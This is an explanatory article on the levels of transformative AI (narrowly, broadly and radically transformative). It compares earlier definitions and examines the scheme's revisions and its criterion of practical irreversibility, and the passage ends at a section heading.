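# Levels of Transformative AI: Narrowly Transformative, Transformative and Radically Transformative

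## What does "transformative AI" mean, and why did researchers want to grade it?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would have very large effects on society, whether or not it thinks as a human does. The best-known definition comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a post for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, which requires a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Researchers in AI governance, the study of the norms, policies and institutions that could steer AI, soon adopted the term, but they did not always require a change that large. Some writers were already using it for the reorganisation of a single industry. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone's *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence* (2022) proposed sorting these uses by the size of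 the change they describe, into narrowly transformative, transformative and radically transformative AI.

### Ability and impact

Older terms for advanced AI describe what it can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can, and "human-level AI" means much the same. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone object that "human-level AI" and "AGI" are vague and do not necessarily capture what matters most for society.

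Surveys have defined advanced AI in different ways. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 and asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task. An earlier pilot, described in the same report's chapter *High-level machine intelligence* (Center for the Governance of AI), asked about computers with the intelligence of an average human being. Katja Grace and colleagues, in a survey of AI researchers, asked about machines that beat all humans at all tasks. A machine could meet the pilot's definition long before it met Grace's.

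The Center for the Governance of AI doubted that wording explained much of the gap between the public and the experts. The median member of the public gave a 54% chance by 2028, while the researchers put the 50% point at 2061. A pilot with different wording had produced a similarly early public forecast (44% by 2027). The similar forecasts are somewhat reassuring about the survey but less so about the terms, since people who answer two different questions alike may not be paying attention to the definitions.

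The more important objection is about what matters. Karnofsky was choosing causes for a funder, and he wanted to know how many people a development would affect and how deeply. AI could have enormous effects while lacking many human abilities. He imagined systems that read the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments, speeding up science as the industrial revolution sped up technology. He also imagined a leap in surveillance from machines that interpret the data, though he thought whether this was transformative would depend on the details. Neither case requires human-like consciousness or general intelligence.

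Karnofsky's forecast was also higher because "transformative AI" is a broader term than "AGI". He put the probability of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and noted that this view depended on there being many possible routes, not all of which require a machine to replicate most functions of the human brain. Someone could therefore give a lower probability for AGI over the same period without disagreeing with him.

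However, because the term describes effects, nobody can test before release whether a system will reorganise an economy, the way an engineer can test whether it writes working code. In the 2019 draft of their paper, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone conceded that one can only hypothesise about which AI systems would lead to which degree of change. History suggests that these guesses will often be poor. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, points out that about ten years passed between Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin and a major funder recognising its worth, and that the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people.

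The newer term has not displaced the older ones. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, still centers on AGI. Its contributors debate whether the greatest risks lie in the race itself or in an "ambiguous pre-AGI period", which is unlikely to have a clear end while AGI has no clear threshold.

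### The earlier definitions side by side

Researchers still disagreed after they moved from defining AI by its abilities to defining it by its impact. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone drew on four earlier works, including the ones by Karnofsky and by Zhang and Dafoe mentioned above. The other two are Dafoe's research agenda for the field of AI governance and Horowitz (2018), *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, an article on what AI means for military power.

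| Work | What counts | What the test looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, rough version | AI that sets off a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution | An effect that has happened |
| Karnofsky, detailed version | Any one of: AI able to do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition; AI able to do, at similar cost, the tasks behind most full-time jobs or over half of world wages in 2016; an AI-centred technology, such as autonomous weapons, that itself drives such a transition | Partly ability, partly effect |
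| Dafoe | "advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power" | A possible effect |
| Horowitz | AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence | Ability |
| Zhang and Dafoe, on high-level machine intelligence | Machines better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks | Ability |

Karnofsky admitted that his rough version leaves a great deal to judgment, including who decides that a transition is comparable to the industrial revolution and how many years must pass before anyone can decide. He wrote the detailed version to help with this, and it does help for jobs and wages, because economists can at least estimate wage shares. But the jobs condition measures what AI systems can do and at what price, so it would still hold if daily life stayed much the same because employers were slow to buy the systems or laws kept them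 out. He accepted that neither version strictly implies the other, but thought that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too.

Dafoe deliberately set a lower bar. Early in the agenda he compares the changes he has in mind to "the nuclear revolution or even the industrial revolution", which were very different in scope. Nuclear weapons altered the balance of power between states but left farms and most workplaces roughly as they were. Since Dafoe requires only a radical change in power, a purely military upheaval could qualify. He doesn't say how to measure "radical", and the phrase "could lead to" means his definition also covers systems that never have the effects they could have had.

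Dafoe also made explicit that "transformative" could refer to changes of different sizes. In a footnote, he calls changes on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution "revolutionary impacts", puts the "mundane reorganization of industries" at the low end, and uses the word himself for the range in between. He thought a broad concept would connect researchers with the wider conversation about AI, most of which is not about revolutions, but might also distract them from the most important impacts. This was effectively a grading scheme, and it predates the first draft of the three-level one by more than a year.

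LessWrong's *Transformative AI*, a glossary entry on a forum where many AI safety researchers write, gives Karnofsky's wording. Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI*, on a sister site, adds that the Center for the Governance of AI reused the definition in 2018. But Dafoe, writing for that centre, quoted the sentence as a forecast of how far AI might go this century, then defined the term more loosely. Readers who relied on the glossary would wrongly credit him with a threshold he had considered and declined.

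Horowitz departs furthest from the rest by arranging AI on a continuum of ability, with AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, at the narrow end and a superintelligent general AI at the other. He places transformative AI in the middle, leaning towards the general end. His source for the term is a 2018 presentation by Dafoe, although Dafoe's own agenda of that year defines it by effects. A program that mastered fifty unrelated board games would seem to go beyond a narrow task without necessarily changing society. Conversely, Horowitz's article is mostly about how narrow applications could shift the balance of power, so on his usage AI could reshape world politics without counting as transformative.

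Zhang and Dafoe open their survey by saying that AI could affect nearly all aspects of society, but their forecasting question is about ability, and they tell respondents to ignore tasks that law or custom reserves for humans, such as serving on a jury. This keeps the question focused on ability but leaves out some factors that would affect how much society changes.

### Everyday use

Outside this small literature, "transformative" and "transformation" have long been ordinary words in business and government. Landing AI, the company of the computer scientist Andrew Ng, called its 2018 guide for managers an "AI Transformation Playbook". A World Economic Forum report of the same year described AI as already "transforming" finance. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports a growing perception that AI will be a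 transformative technology for international security, but little clarity about how. These uses concern one company, one industry or one field of policy, and some of them describe the present. A minister who has read the finance report and a researcher who has read Karnofsky can therefore use the word in different senses without realising it.

### Electricity and other general purpose technologies

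Economists have closely studied a kind of change that is larger than a changed industry but smaller than a new industrial revolution. In a 1995 paper, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the name "general purpose technology" to a technology that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and makes further invention easier in the sectors that adopt it. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar later set four conditions. The technology must be single and recognisable, begin with much room for improvement and end in wide use, have many different uses, and create many spillovers, meaning effects on other technologies and on people who neither make nor buy it.

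Electricity meets all four criteria. It is one recognisable technology, the generation and delivery of current. Early systems were costly and unreliable, and engineers improved them for decades. Electricity came to power lamps, motors and telegraphs. It also had spillovers, such as changes to factory layouts. Factories had lined up their machines along a shaft turned by a steam engine, but once each machine could have its own motor, they could arrange the floor to suit the work.

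A change as large as electrification could be well under way before it shows up in the usual statistics. Productivity may stall or even fall before it rises, because firms must first pay for new infrastructure and training, and old skills lose their value. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

The term "general purpose technology" also doesn't specify how large a technology's effects must be. Lipsey and his co-authors counted twenty-four such technologies in history. Their list includes the domestication of plants and the steam engine, which belong to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, as well as the airplane and lean production. Dafoe and Horowitz both call AI a general purpose technology, but that doesn't tell us whether its effects will be closer to those of the airplane or the steam engine. Economists also disagree about which technologies qualify.

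### One sentence, three forecasts

Readers could interpret the sentence "AI will be transformative by 2035" in different ways. A hospital manager might take it to mean that software will read most medical scans and that radiology departments will never go back to their old staffing. An economist might expect AI to matter as much as electricity, with uses in most kinds of work and a broad rise in productivity. A reader of Karnofsky would take it to mean that by 2035 humanity will have entered a transition as deep as the one that took most people off the land.

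One person could consistently give the first reading a probability of 95%, the second 40% and the third 5% (illustrative figures). A survey that used the sentence without a definition would mix the three answers, so its average would not be a forecast for any one reading. Similarly, a sceptic who denies that a new industrial revolution is coming and an enthusiast who points to AI in radiology can both be right without answering each other, because they are talking about different things.

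The readings also call for different preparations. Changes to a radiology department would involve medical regulators and training budgets, while a change on the scale of electricity would involve schools, tax systems and labour law across whole countries. At the most extreme level, Dafoe worries about durable totalitarianism, war between great powers, and superhuman systems that do not share human values. According to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of the field's vocabulary, the terms people use for a technology also support different regulatory analogies and affect how legislators draft laws.

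### From a 2019 draft to *Futures*

Gruetzemacher approached the problem as a forecaster, and forecasters presumably notice the lack of an agreed meaning for "transformative AI" sooner than most. In 2019 he published a survey of experts on the subject with David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee. That year he and Whittlestone, who works on AI policy, also posted a first version of their paper as a preprint. Its conclusion distinguished only between change on the scale of one general purpose technology and change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The version in the 2022 volume of the journal *Futures* had three levels, the lowest for change mainly within one domain. All three still centered on practically irreversible change, meaning change that no one could realistically undo.

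Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wanted to grade transformative AI partly because they thought discussion had focused on the immediate effects of existing AI and the prospect of human-level or superintelligent machines, neglecting the possibilities in between. In the later version of their paper, they judged it plausible that AI would bring change of this middle size within a decade, and they believed governments were unprepared. They expected such change to come before anything more radical in most scenarios, and perhaps to complicate it. They thought a severe case might even contribute directly to a catastrophe, for instance by worsening the risks from biotechnology or nuclear weapons, and that research preparing only for a sudden leap to superintelligence would be of little help there. In the 2019 draft, they acknowledged that their distinction might be crude but still recommended it, alongside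 a more nuanced discussion of degrees.

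## What are the three levels, and what does each one add?

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone grade an AI technology by the change it could bring to society. For narrowly transformative AI, the change must be practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available. For transformative AI, the change must also be broad, and for radically transformative AI it must be extreme as well. The levels apply to any AI "technology or application", from something as specific as face-recognition cameras to something as general as language models.

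### The definitions and their examples

The fullest definitions come from their 2021 draft, the last before the article appeared in *Futures*.

| Level | The change it could lead to | Historical analogue | AI examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible, and mainly in one domain or sector, such as warfare | Nuclear weapons | Surveillance technology, drone swarms |
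| Transformative AI (the middle level) | Practically irreversible, and broad enough to affect most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Scaled language models, offline reinforcement learning |
| Radically transformative AI | Meets the middle level's criteria, and is extreme enough either to radically change the usual measures of human progress and well-being or to reverse trends that people had thought practically irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions, which the scheme calls production revolutions | Systems that can do most economically relevant work |

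Nuclear weapons are the model for the lowest level, narrowly transformative AI, because they altered relations between states but changed little of daily life. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone expect a similar effect from AI that lets a state track its population, or from large groups of armed drones that coordinate without a pilot for each one. These would permanently change policing or warfare but affect the rest of life much less.

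"Narrowly" describes where the effects fall, not what the system can do. A very general system might make a lasting difference only to translation, while many specialised systems could together affect almost everything. Gruetzemacher's earlier survey of experts with Paradice and Lee, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), defined "narrow AI" as systems that engineers create for one task or class of tasks, and counted such systems as transformative if they replaced enough human labour. So narrow AI can be much more than narrowly transformative.

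The middle level adds breadth, as the combustion engine did when it put tractors on farms and tanks on battlefields and let people live far from their work. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's main indicator of this level is a "productivity bonus", a pervasive rise in economic productivity. In their 2020 draft, they conceded that treating this as the only effect would be an oversimplification, and that the effects on other areas of life might be at least as important to prepare for.

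Their AI examples at this level also became more specific. In 2020 they wrote of the widespread use of learning algorithms in society, and by 2021 they named two lines of research. Scaled language models learn from very large amounts of text and tend to improve as developers add data and computing power. Offline reinforcement learning trains a system on records of past decisions, so it doesn't have to learn by trial and error in places like hospitals, where mistakes can do serious harm. Both could be useful in many industries, which is presumably why they seemed like candidates for the middle level.

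The top level, radically transformative AI, adds more extreme change, and it is the only level whose historical analogues are the agricultural and industrial revolutions rather than a technology. In their 2020 draft, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone noted that there is no clear evidence or consensus that any single technology has caused change on this scale by itself. Clusters of technologies seem to have done so, perhaps together with other social factors. But they also wrote that a single critical technology drove each revolution, at least initially. Plant domestication drove the agricultural revolution, and steam power drove the industrial one.

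The two claims are compatible, because one technology can start a transition that others complete. But the choice between them matters when judging AI. If starting the transition is enough, a crude early AI system could qualify, as an early steam engine would have. If the technology has to bring about the transition by itself, perhaps no technology in history has qualified.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought AI might be unusual here because it is less a single technology than an underlying method that produces a cluster of technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robotics. They found it plausible that radical change could come either from one AI technology, such as a human-level system, or from a cluster. They expected some readers to doubt that even human-level AI would match the industrial revolution by itself, and others to think change that large would come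 well before human-level AI.

The levels rank changes only by size. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that changes at any level could have very positive or very negative outcomes.

### Three questions in order

The definitions amount to a short procedure for grading a technology:

1. Could it lead to practically irreversible change? If not, it is off the scale.
2. Would that change be broad enough to affect most important aspects of life and society? If it would instead fall mainly within one domain, the technology is narrowly transformative.
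3. Would the change also be extreme enough to equal a production revolution? If not, the technology is at the middle level. If so, it is radically transformative.

Nuclear weapons pass the first question because no government could make the rest of the world forget how to build them. They fail the second because their effects have mostly been on war and diplomacy. The procedure ends there, before the question about extremity, so one bomb's ability to destroy a city doesn't affect their level.

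For electricity, the answer to the first two questions is "yes". A country could dismantle its grid, but it is hard to imagine any group with the will and the means to make people live without power. Electricity also reached homes, factories, hospitals and armies. Under the scheme, the answer to the third question is "no", but this takes much more judgment because it depends on how one measures extremity. Electrification greatly improved living standards, and a "yes" would not be an obvious mistake.

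The industrial revolution meets the criteria for all three levels. It moved most people in the industrialising countries off the land and marked the start of sustained growth in income per person.

Unlike the other two questions, the first only determines whether a technology gets a level at all. A photo-editing app with a billion users gets no level if people could drop it next year without much trouble. Once a change passes, being even harder to undo doesn't raise its level. Irreversibility is therefore the most important judgment in the scheme, because wrongly judging a technology's effects reversible would take it off the scale, however large those effects were.

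### How the scheme changed between 2019 and 2021

In the 2019 draft, which had no narrow level, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compared changes on three dimensions: generality (how many areas of life a change affects), fundamentality (how deeply it alters the basic ways people live), and extremity (how large it is). They also discussed which abilities AI might need to reach each level, using the survey's idea of a "broadly capable system", a single algorithm that can achieve a wide variety of tasks.

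The 2019 draft had only two levels, so it had no category for a lasting change limited to one industry or to warfare. It listed nuclear power alongside technologies like electricity as an example of non-radical transformation. Nuclear power seems to fit the later criteria for that level poorly, because it is one of several ways to generate electricity, and households on a nuclear grid live much like households on a coal grid. Its adoption isn't obviously irreversible either, since Germany closed its last reactors in 2023.

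The 2020 draft added the narrow level, with nuclear weapons as its model. Nuclear physics supplied an example of what is now the middle level in 2019, and of the lowest level in 2020. This is partly because weapons and power stations are different applications, which can have different levels under the scheme. But the classification also depends on which levels are available. In 2019, a technology that had clearly changed something important without causing an industrial revolution could only go in the lower of the two categories.

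In the same revision they reduced the three dimensions to two, replacing generality with breadth, keeping extremity, and dropping fundamentality. This made the scheme easier to use, because fundamentality and extremity are hard to separate. A change to the basic ways people live will usually be a large one too. However, fundamentality might have been useful for describing nuclear weapons, which fundamentally changed how the most powerful states protect themselves but affected only a small part of life.

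The 2021 draft added a second way for AI to reach the top level. AI could qualify either by radically changing the measures of human progress or by reversing social trends that people had thought practically irreversible. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's example was the inequality left by colonialism. They argued that many nations had long been locked into its effects to some degree, and that people may until recently have thought economic equality virtually impossible. They thought radically transformative AI might easily reverse such inequalities, but that it could also strengthen them.

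The addition fits the idea of a change as large as the industrial revolution fairly well, since the industrial revolution also ended conditions that must have looked permanent, such as near-universal poverty. The top level also requires everything the middle level does, which excludes some small changes that would meet the added condition alone. For example, AI tutors might revive a dying language whose decline linguists had thought final, without changing much for anyone outside the community that speaks it.

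The new clause affects what "irreversible" can mean. If AI could undo the legacy of colonialism, that legacy was irreversible only given the knowledge and resources people had before. The same must be true of any change AI brings about, since a later technology might undo it. For the scheme to be consistent, "practically irreversible" has to mean irreversible with the knowledge and resources of a particular period.

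### Two dimensions on one ladder

Breadth and extremity are separate dimensions. If each can be low or high, there are four kinds of practically irreversible change, but the scheme has three levels:

| | Less extreme | As extreme as a production revolution, within its scope |
|---|---|---|
| **Mainly one domain** | Narrowly transformative | Narrowly transformative |
| **Most of life and society** | Middle level | Radically transformative |

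Both cells in the top row are called narrowly transformative. This level would include software that permanently reorganised how radiologists work, which is the kind of mundane change to an industry that Dafoe put at the low end of his range. The model case for the level, however, is nuclear weapons, which historians of warfare would probably rank among the largest changes in their subject.

Moving from the narrow to the middle level means affecting more of life, while moving from the middle to the radical level means having a larger effect. A change confined to one domain would stay at the narrow level even if it became a hundred times more extreme, so a higher-level technology isn't always more important or more dangerous. Ranking technologies by level to decide which deserve the most caution would put the combustion engine above the hydrogen bomb.

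Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge in a footnote that their levels combine two dimensions. This has some advantages, since three names are easier to explain to a minister than a grid, and extreme changes in one domain may soon spread to others. They made a version of the second point in 2020, when they accepted that AI surveillance could have much wider effects than they had suggested if it led to robust authoritarianism, and that autonomous weapons could too if they led to an unprecedented conflict between great powers. If these cases are typical, the top right cell is mostly a stage that technologies pass through on the way to the bottom row, and omitting it loses little.

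Their own model case is evidence against this. They observed that nuclear weapons don't seem to have led to more broadly transformative technologies, at least not directly. The weapons' effects have been extreme and mostly confined to one domain since 1945. One case can't establish how often this happens. But AI could well have its most extreme effects in warfare or surveillance, so the missing distinction seems a bigger problem for AI than for most technologies.

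Karnofsky's detailed definition, by contrast, lets surveillance or autonomous weapons count as transformative AI if they drive a transition like the industrial revolution. This doesn't strictly contradict the three-level scheme, because a weapon that drove such a transition would no longer have effects mainly in one domain. But Karnofsky lists autonomous weapons as a possible route to the largest changes, while the scheme uses them as an example of the smallest. A reader who saw only the scheme's examples might worry about them too little.

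### Which levels include which

Radically transformative AI must also meet the criteria for the middle level, transformative AI. An AI system therefore can't be more likely to reach the radical level than the middle one.

The narrow level sits outside this nesting because its changes fall mainly within one domain, so a broad change cannot also be a narrow one. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives a technology a 30% chance of ending up narrowly transformative, a 25% chance of reaching the middle level and a 5% chance of being radically transformative. The 5% is already part of the 25%, but the 30% is separate, so the chance that the technology reaches any level is 55%. Someone who assumed that all three levels were nested would put that chance at 30%, and would be puzzled if a technology became less likely to be narrowly transformative because it was spreading faster than expected.

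There is also a gap between the narrow and middle levels. AI could irreversibly change medicine, education and the law but leave farming, manufacturing, war and family life roughly as they were. Its effects wouldn't fall mainly in one domain, but they might not reach most important aspects of life either. The upper edge of this gap is uncertain because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define the middle level as requiring effects on *most* important aspects of life and society, but describe it in their conclusion as change "across all of society". The second wording is stricter and makes the gap much larger.

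Treating "narrow" as everything short of the middle level might close the gap, but the narrow level would then include changes to three or four sectors at once, which the word doesn't describe well. Another option is to count domains, but someone would have to decide whether "health" is one domain or whether surgery, drug discovery and nursing are three. Neither problem is fatal, and most of the scheme's examples are far from the boundary, but AI that affects several professions doing similar office work could easily fall close to it.

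### Two meanings of "transformative AI"

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe three levels on which AI "might be said to be transformative". They use "transformative AI" both as a general term for all three and as the name of the middle one. So narrowly transformative AI is transformative AI in the first sense but not the second.

The scheme sets a lower bar for "transformative AI" than Karnofsky did. AI comparable to electricity is enough, and change on the scale of the industrial revolution is called *radically* transformative. Gruetzemacher's own usage shifted in the same way. In a 2019 survey, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee defined transformative AI as AI that replaces humans in at least half of all economically useful work, which is close to the scheme's later example of the radical level. They wrote that this definition left substantial ambiguity, so they asked about several different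 scenarios.

There was a reasonable case for lowering the bar, because many people already understood the term in a weaker sense. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, posted six months before the first draft of the scheme appeared, Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser (2019) reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it unless they already knew the organisation's work. He partly blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which sounds similar but usually refers to something much smaller. He chose to keep the term and explain the scale, using charts of human well-being in which the industrial revolution dwarfs the Black Death and both world wars. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone instead used "transformative AI" for the smaller meaning and "radically transformative AI" for the larger one.

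Their renaming matches ordinary usage better, but it only works if specialists adopt it, and many have not. *Components of strategic clarity*, part of a draft report on the long-term governance of AI, defines transformative AI by its "extreme and practically irreversible effects" on the long-term trajectory of society. These include disruption comparable to the industrial revolution, potential existential risks, or both. Like the three-level scheme, this definition requires irreversibility, but it uses the unqualified term "transformative AI" for Karnofsky's threshold. It also has no separate test of breadth, so an AI weapon that threatened human survival but left most of daily life unchanged could count as transformative. In the three-level scheme, the same weapon might be only narrowly transformative.

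Economists have mostly kept the high bar, and some have raised it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on existential risk and growth, defines transformative AI as algorithms that let machines do every economically valuable task better than humans, which would fully automate human labour if implemented. The paper then quotes Karnofsky's sentence about the agricultural and industrial revolutions, as though the two definitions were equivalent. But it sets the bar somewhat above AGI, because the AI must also be widely applicable in the economy, whereas Karnofsky wanted a term that was mostly *less* restrictive than AGI.

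The September 2026 paper *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* uses the same demanding definition and also treats transformation as a matter of degree. It models a series of "increasingly transformative scenarios", from AI as a tool that people use, through the full automation of some essential tasks, to the automation of all of them. Only the last involves "transformative AI". The title therefore refers to the end of human labour, though a reader could easily think the paper's proposals are for the sort of change that electricity brought.

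Four years after the article in *Futures*, "transformative AI" on its own can mean anything from a change on the scale of electricity to the automation of all work, so it is safest to check which author is using it. "Radically transformative AI" has been less ambiguous because it had no earlier meaning. A new name for the middle level, such as "broadly transformative AI", would have avoided most of the confusion and made clear what that level adds to the narrow one.

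### What "potential" does to the definitions

Karnofsky defines transformative AI as AI that "precipitates" a transition. In the three-level scheme, a technology needs only the *potential* to lead to the relevant change. This lets people use the levels before the change has happened, when policy is most useful. The Institute for Law & AI warns that definitions based on impact may be reactive and less suitable for regulation, because people may only be able to judge the impact in retrospect. Adding "potential" partly solves this problem, but it makes the label a forecast. Two people who agree about everything an AI system has done so far could still put it at different levels because they expect different things from it.

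The definitions also don't specify how likely the change has to be. Almost any general AI technology has some chance of leading to radical change, so if any chance were enough, the top level would include almost all of them and the lower levels would be nearly empty. If the change had to be more likely than not, a technology with a one-in-five chance of causing a new industrial revolution wouldn't qualify for the top level. Policymakers may not want either reading, because a one-in-five chance of something that large is well worth preparing for but isn't the same as expecting it.

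A footnote by Muehlhauser suggests a middle course. Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect effects on the scale of the industrial revolution within a few decades, but it thought there was a decent chance that developments in AI would have more or less "locked in" those effects by then. He compared this with the industrial revolution, whose eventual effects may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, although most of them came later. Being locked in is a much stronger condition than having potential, and it is also harder to recognise at the time. An observer in 1810 would have had little reason to be confident that the effects were guaranteed.

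If "potential" is read literally, without limits, nuclear weapons belong at the top of the scale. An all-out nuclear war could kill a large part of humanity and end industrial society in many countries, a change that would be irreversible, broad and extreme. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put nuclear weapons at the bottom because they consider what the weapons have done since 1945. In effect, they judge past technologies by the changes those technologies have caused and AI by the changes it could cause, and these two methods can give different answers for the same technology.

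One fix would be to grade a technology only by the changes it would probably bring in ordinary, widespread use, leaving out the worst cases. Nuclear weapons would then stay at the narrow level, because their ordinary effects come from states possessing them and not firing them. But much of the concern about advanced AI is about the worst cases, and this rule would exclude many of the scenarios that made governance researchers interested in the subject. It seems better to keep the worst cases and state their odds, for example by saying that a technology is narrowly transformative in the most likely case and has a 5% chance of being radically transformative.

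Defining the level by potential also makes it possible to call AI radically transformative before anyone has released it. This happens routinely in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams play governments and technology companies competing to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of the game and uses "radically transformative AI" for the most advanced technology that players can reach. Losing teams often turned to military action to stop the winner from deploying it. They were treating the AI as radically transformative before it had transformed anything, which makes sense if the label is about potential but not under Karnofsky's wording. A predefined technology tree determines when a team in the game has reached this level, whereas governments watching a real competitor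 would have to decide from a forecast.

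## When is a change irreversible, and who could tell?

The first test for all three levels is whether anyone could realistically undo the change. Governments have faced similar questions about the environment for decades, because losing a species calls for more caution than polluting a river that will recover. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone took their criterion from environmental policy and then relaxed it.

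### Three conditions and a weaker test

The energy economist Aviel Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, complained that the literature on decision-making defined reversibility poorly. He proposed "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system". As Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone summarise his account, a change is irreversible if:

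1. its effects last a long time;
2. revoking it is impossible or extremely costly;
3. it destroys or creates something that has no functional equivalent.

The third condition takes the most judgment. Verbruggen notes that whether one thing can substitute for another depends on how much weight people give to its function and how much to its strict identity. A company that only wants readable manuals may treat machine translation as a full substitute for human translators, while a novelist may not. They could disagree about whether the software had destroyed something irreplaceable even if they agreed on every fact about it.

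Verbruggen also treats reversibility as a matter of degree, ranging from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with absolute irreversibility only at the far end. He thinks that once people have settled what counts as a substitute, they can measure how revocable an action is by the cost of revoking it, which changes over time.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use a yes-or-no test instead, calling a change practically irreversible if no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. This is weaker than strict irreversibility because it includes changes, such as electrification, that humanity could reverse in principle. Without the word "practically", almost no social change would qualify and the scale would be nearly empty. The drawback is that reversibility is a matter of degree, so two technologies that get different answers may differ very little.

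### Dependence and changed incentives

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe two ways in which a change can become practically irreversible. The first is dependence, and their example is electricity. When only a few streets had electric lamps, a town could have gone back to gas for the price of some equipment. Then people built water pumps, refrigerators, hospitals and telephone networks that all needed electricity, and each addition made it harder to give up. The change became practically irreversible through many such additions rather than a single decision.

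The second is a change in incentives. The 2019 draft describes how the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki irreversibly changed the calculations behind conflicts between great powers. Daily life doesn't depend on nuclear weapons the way a hospital depends on electricity, but a state that disarms alone is exposed to states that keep their weapons. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal around 1990, which reversed its own programme but did little to change how the United States and Russia deal with each other. Even if every state disarmed, each would have to worry that another might rebuild first.

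The two mechanisms, incentives and dependence, call for different remedies. Coordination helps with incentives, since states that disarm together under inspection lose much less than a state that disarms alone. It does little for dependence, because a country without electricity loses the use of its refrigerators whatever its neighbours do. People who depend on something need a substitute, or time to rebuild what they gave up. AI could cause both kinds of change. A firm that has let its experienced staff go depends on the software that replaced them, while a firm that would happily drop the software but fears its competitors has an incentive problem. An industry-wide law could let the second firm drop the software, but the first would still lack the staff to work without it.

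An observer would also look for different evidence of dependence and of changed incentives. For dependence, they would check what is left of the old way of doing things, such as training courses, spare equipment and people who remember how to use it. For changed incentives, they would check what happens to those who give up a technology alone, and whether they can keep doing without it.

### Keyboards and biased software

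The stricter conditions and the weaker test agree on the scheme's two main examples. They give different answers for a keyboard layout, and biased software is hard to classify under either.

| Change | Long-lasting? | Extremely costly to revoke? | No functional equivalent? | Practically irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Yes | Yes | Yes, for many uses | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes, and the knowledge may be impossible to erase | Yes | Yes |
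| QWERTY keyboard | Yes, since the 1870s | For the world, perhaps; for one typist, no | No, other layouts do the same job | Apparently yes |
| Bias in AI software | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | No, according to the scheme |

Lock-in, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the term, happens when so many people use a technology for some purpose that changing course becomes extremely difficult or even impossible. Their example is the QWERTY layout, which dates from a typewriter patent of 1878. They note that it is very unlikely to change, even though it is now commonly thought suboptimal. They mean lock-in to be neutral about quality, so QWERTY would still be an example if it were the best layout available.

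If a locked-in keyboard passes the test, it seems to belong on the same scale as nuclear weapons, which can't be the intended result. Verbruggen's third condition would exclude it, because other layouts have the same function. The 2019 draft also guarded against this by requiring irreversible change to some *important* domain or aspect of society. The 2021 definition of the lowest level refers only to "a specific domain or sector", although the paper later still mentions important domains. Typing is arguably not a sector of society, so the scheme can probably exclude QWERTY either way. But this relies on a judgment of importance that the definition no longer states, and irreversibility alone does not separate large changes from trivial ones.

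Bias is the more serious case because the test excludes something many people consider important. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say in a footnote that their framework leaves out racial and gender bias in computer vision and language software. They say they are not ignoring these issues, but think the issues lack the potential for practically irreversible change. They reason that humanity has made much progress on such bias over the past century, so it must be reversible to some significant degree.

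There is a good case for this. Developers can retrain or withdraw a face-recognition system that misidentifies some groups more often than others, and regulators can measure the difference. Neither of the scheme's two mechanisms clearly applies, because few people depend on software being biased, and a company that corrects its product does not usually put itself at a disadvantage to rivals that haven't corrected theirs.

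However, the argument from a century of progress is weak. It concerns prejudice in society, not bias in the software that institutions run on, and the progress was slow, partial and the work of large political movements. If a change that takes a hundred years to partly undo counts as reversible, few changes will count as irreversible. The same paper suggests that colonialism's economic effects may have locked many nations in for a long time, even though most colonies won independence within that century. It is hard to see why those effects count as locked in while prejudice counts as reversible.

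Correcting the software also cannot undo the harm it has already done, such as the years a man spent in prison after a false match. And if many employers, banks and courts relied on a few models, whose output then helped to train later models, a bias could become difficult to trace and remove. Nobody knows how likely this is. But the scheme's test is only whether AI has the *potential* for irreversible change, so a blanket exclusion of bias requires confidence that bias could not cause such change. The exclusion seems right for a single biased product but too strong for bias in general.

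### Who would have to undo it, and for how long?

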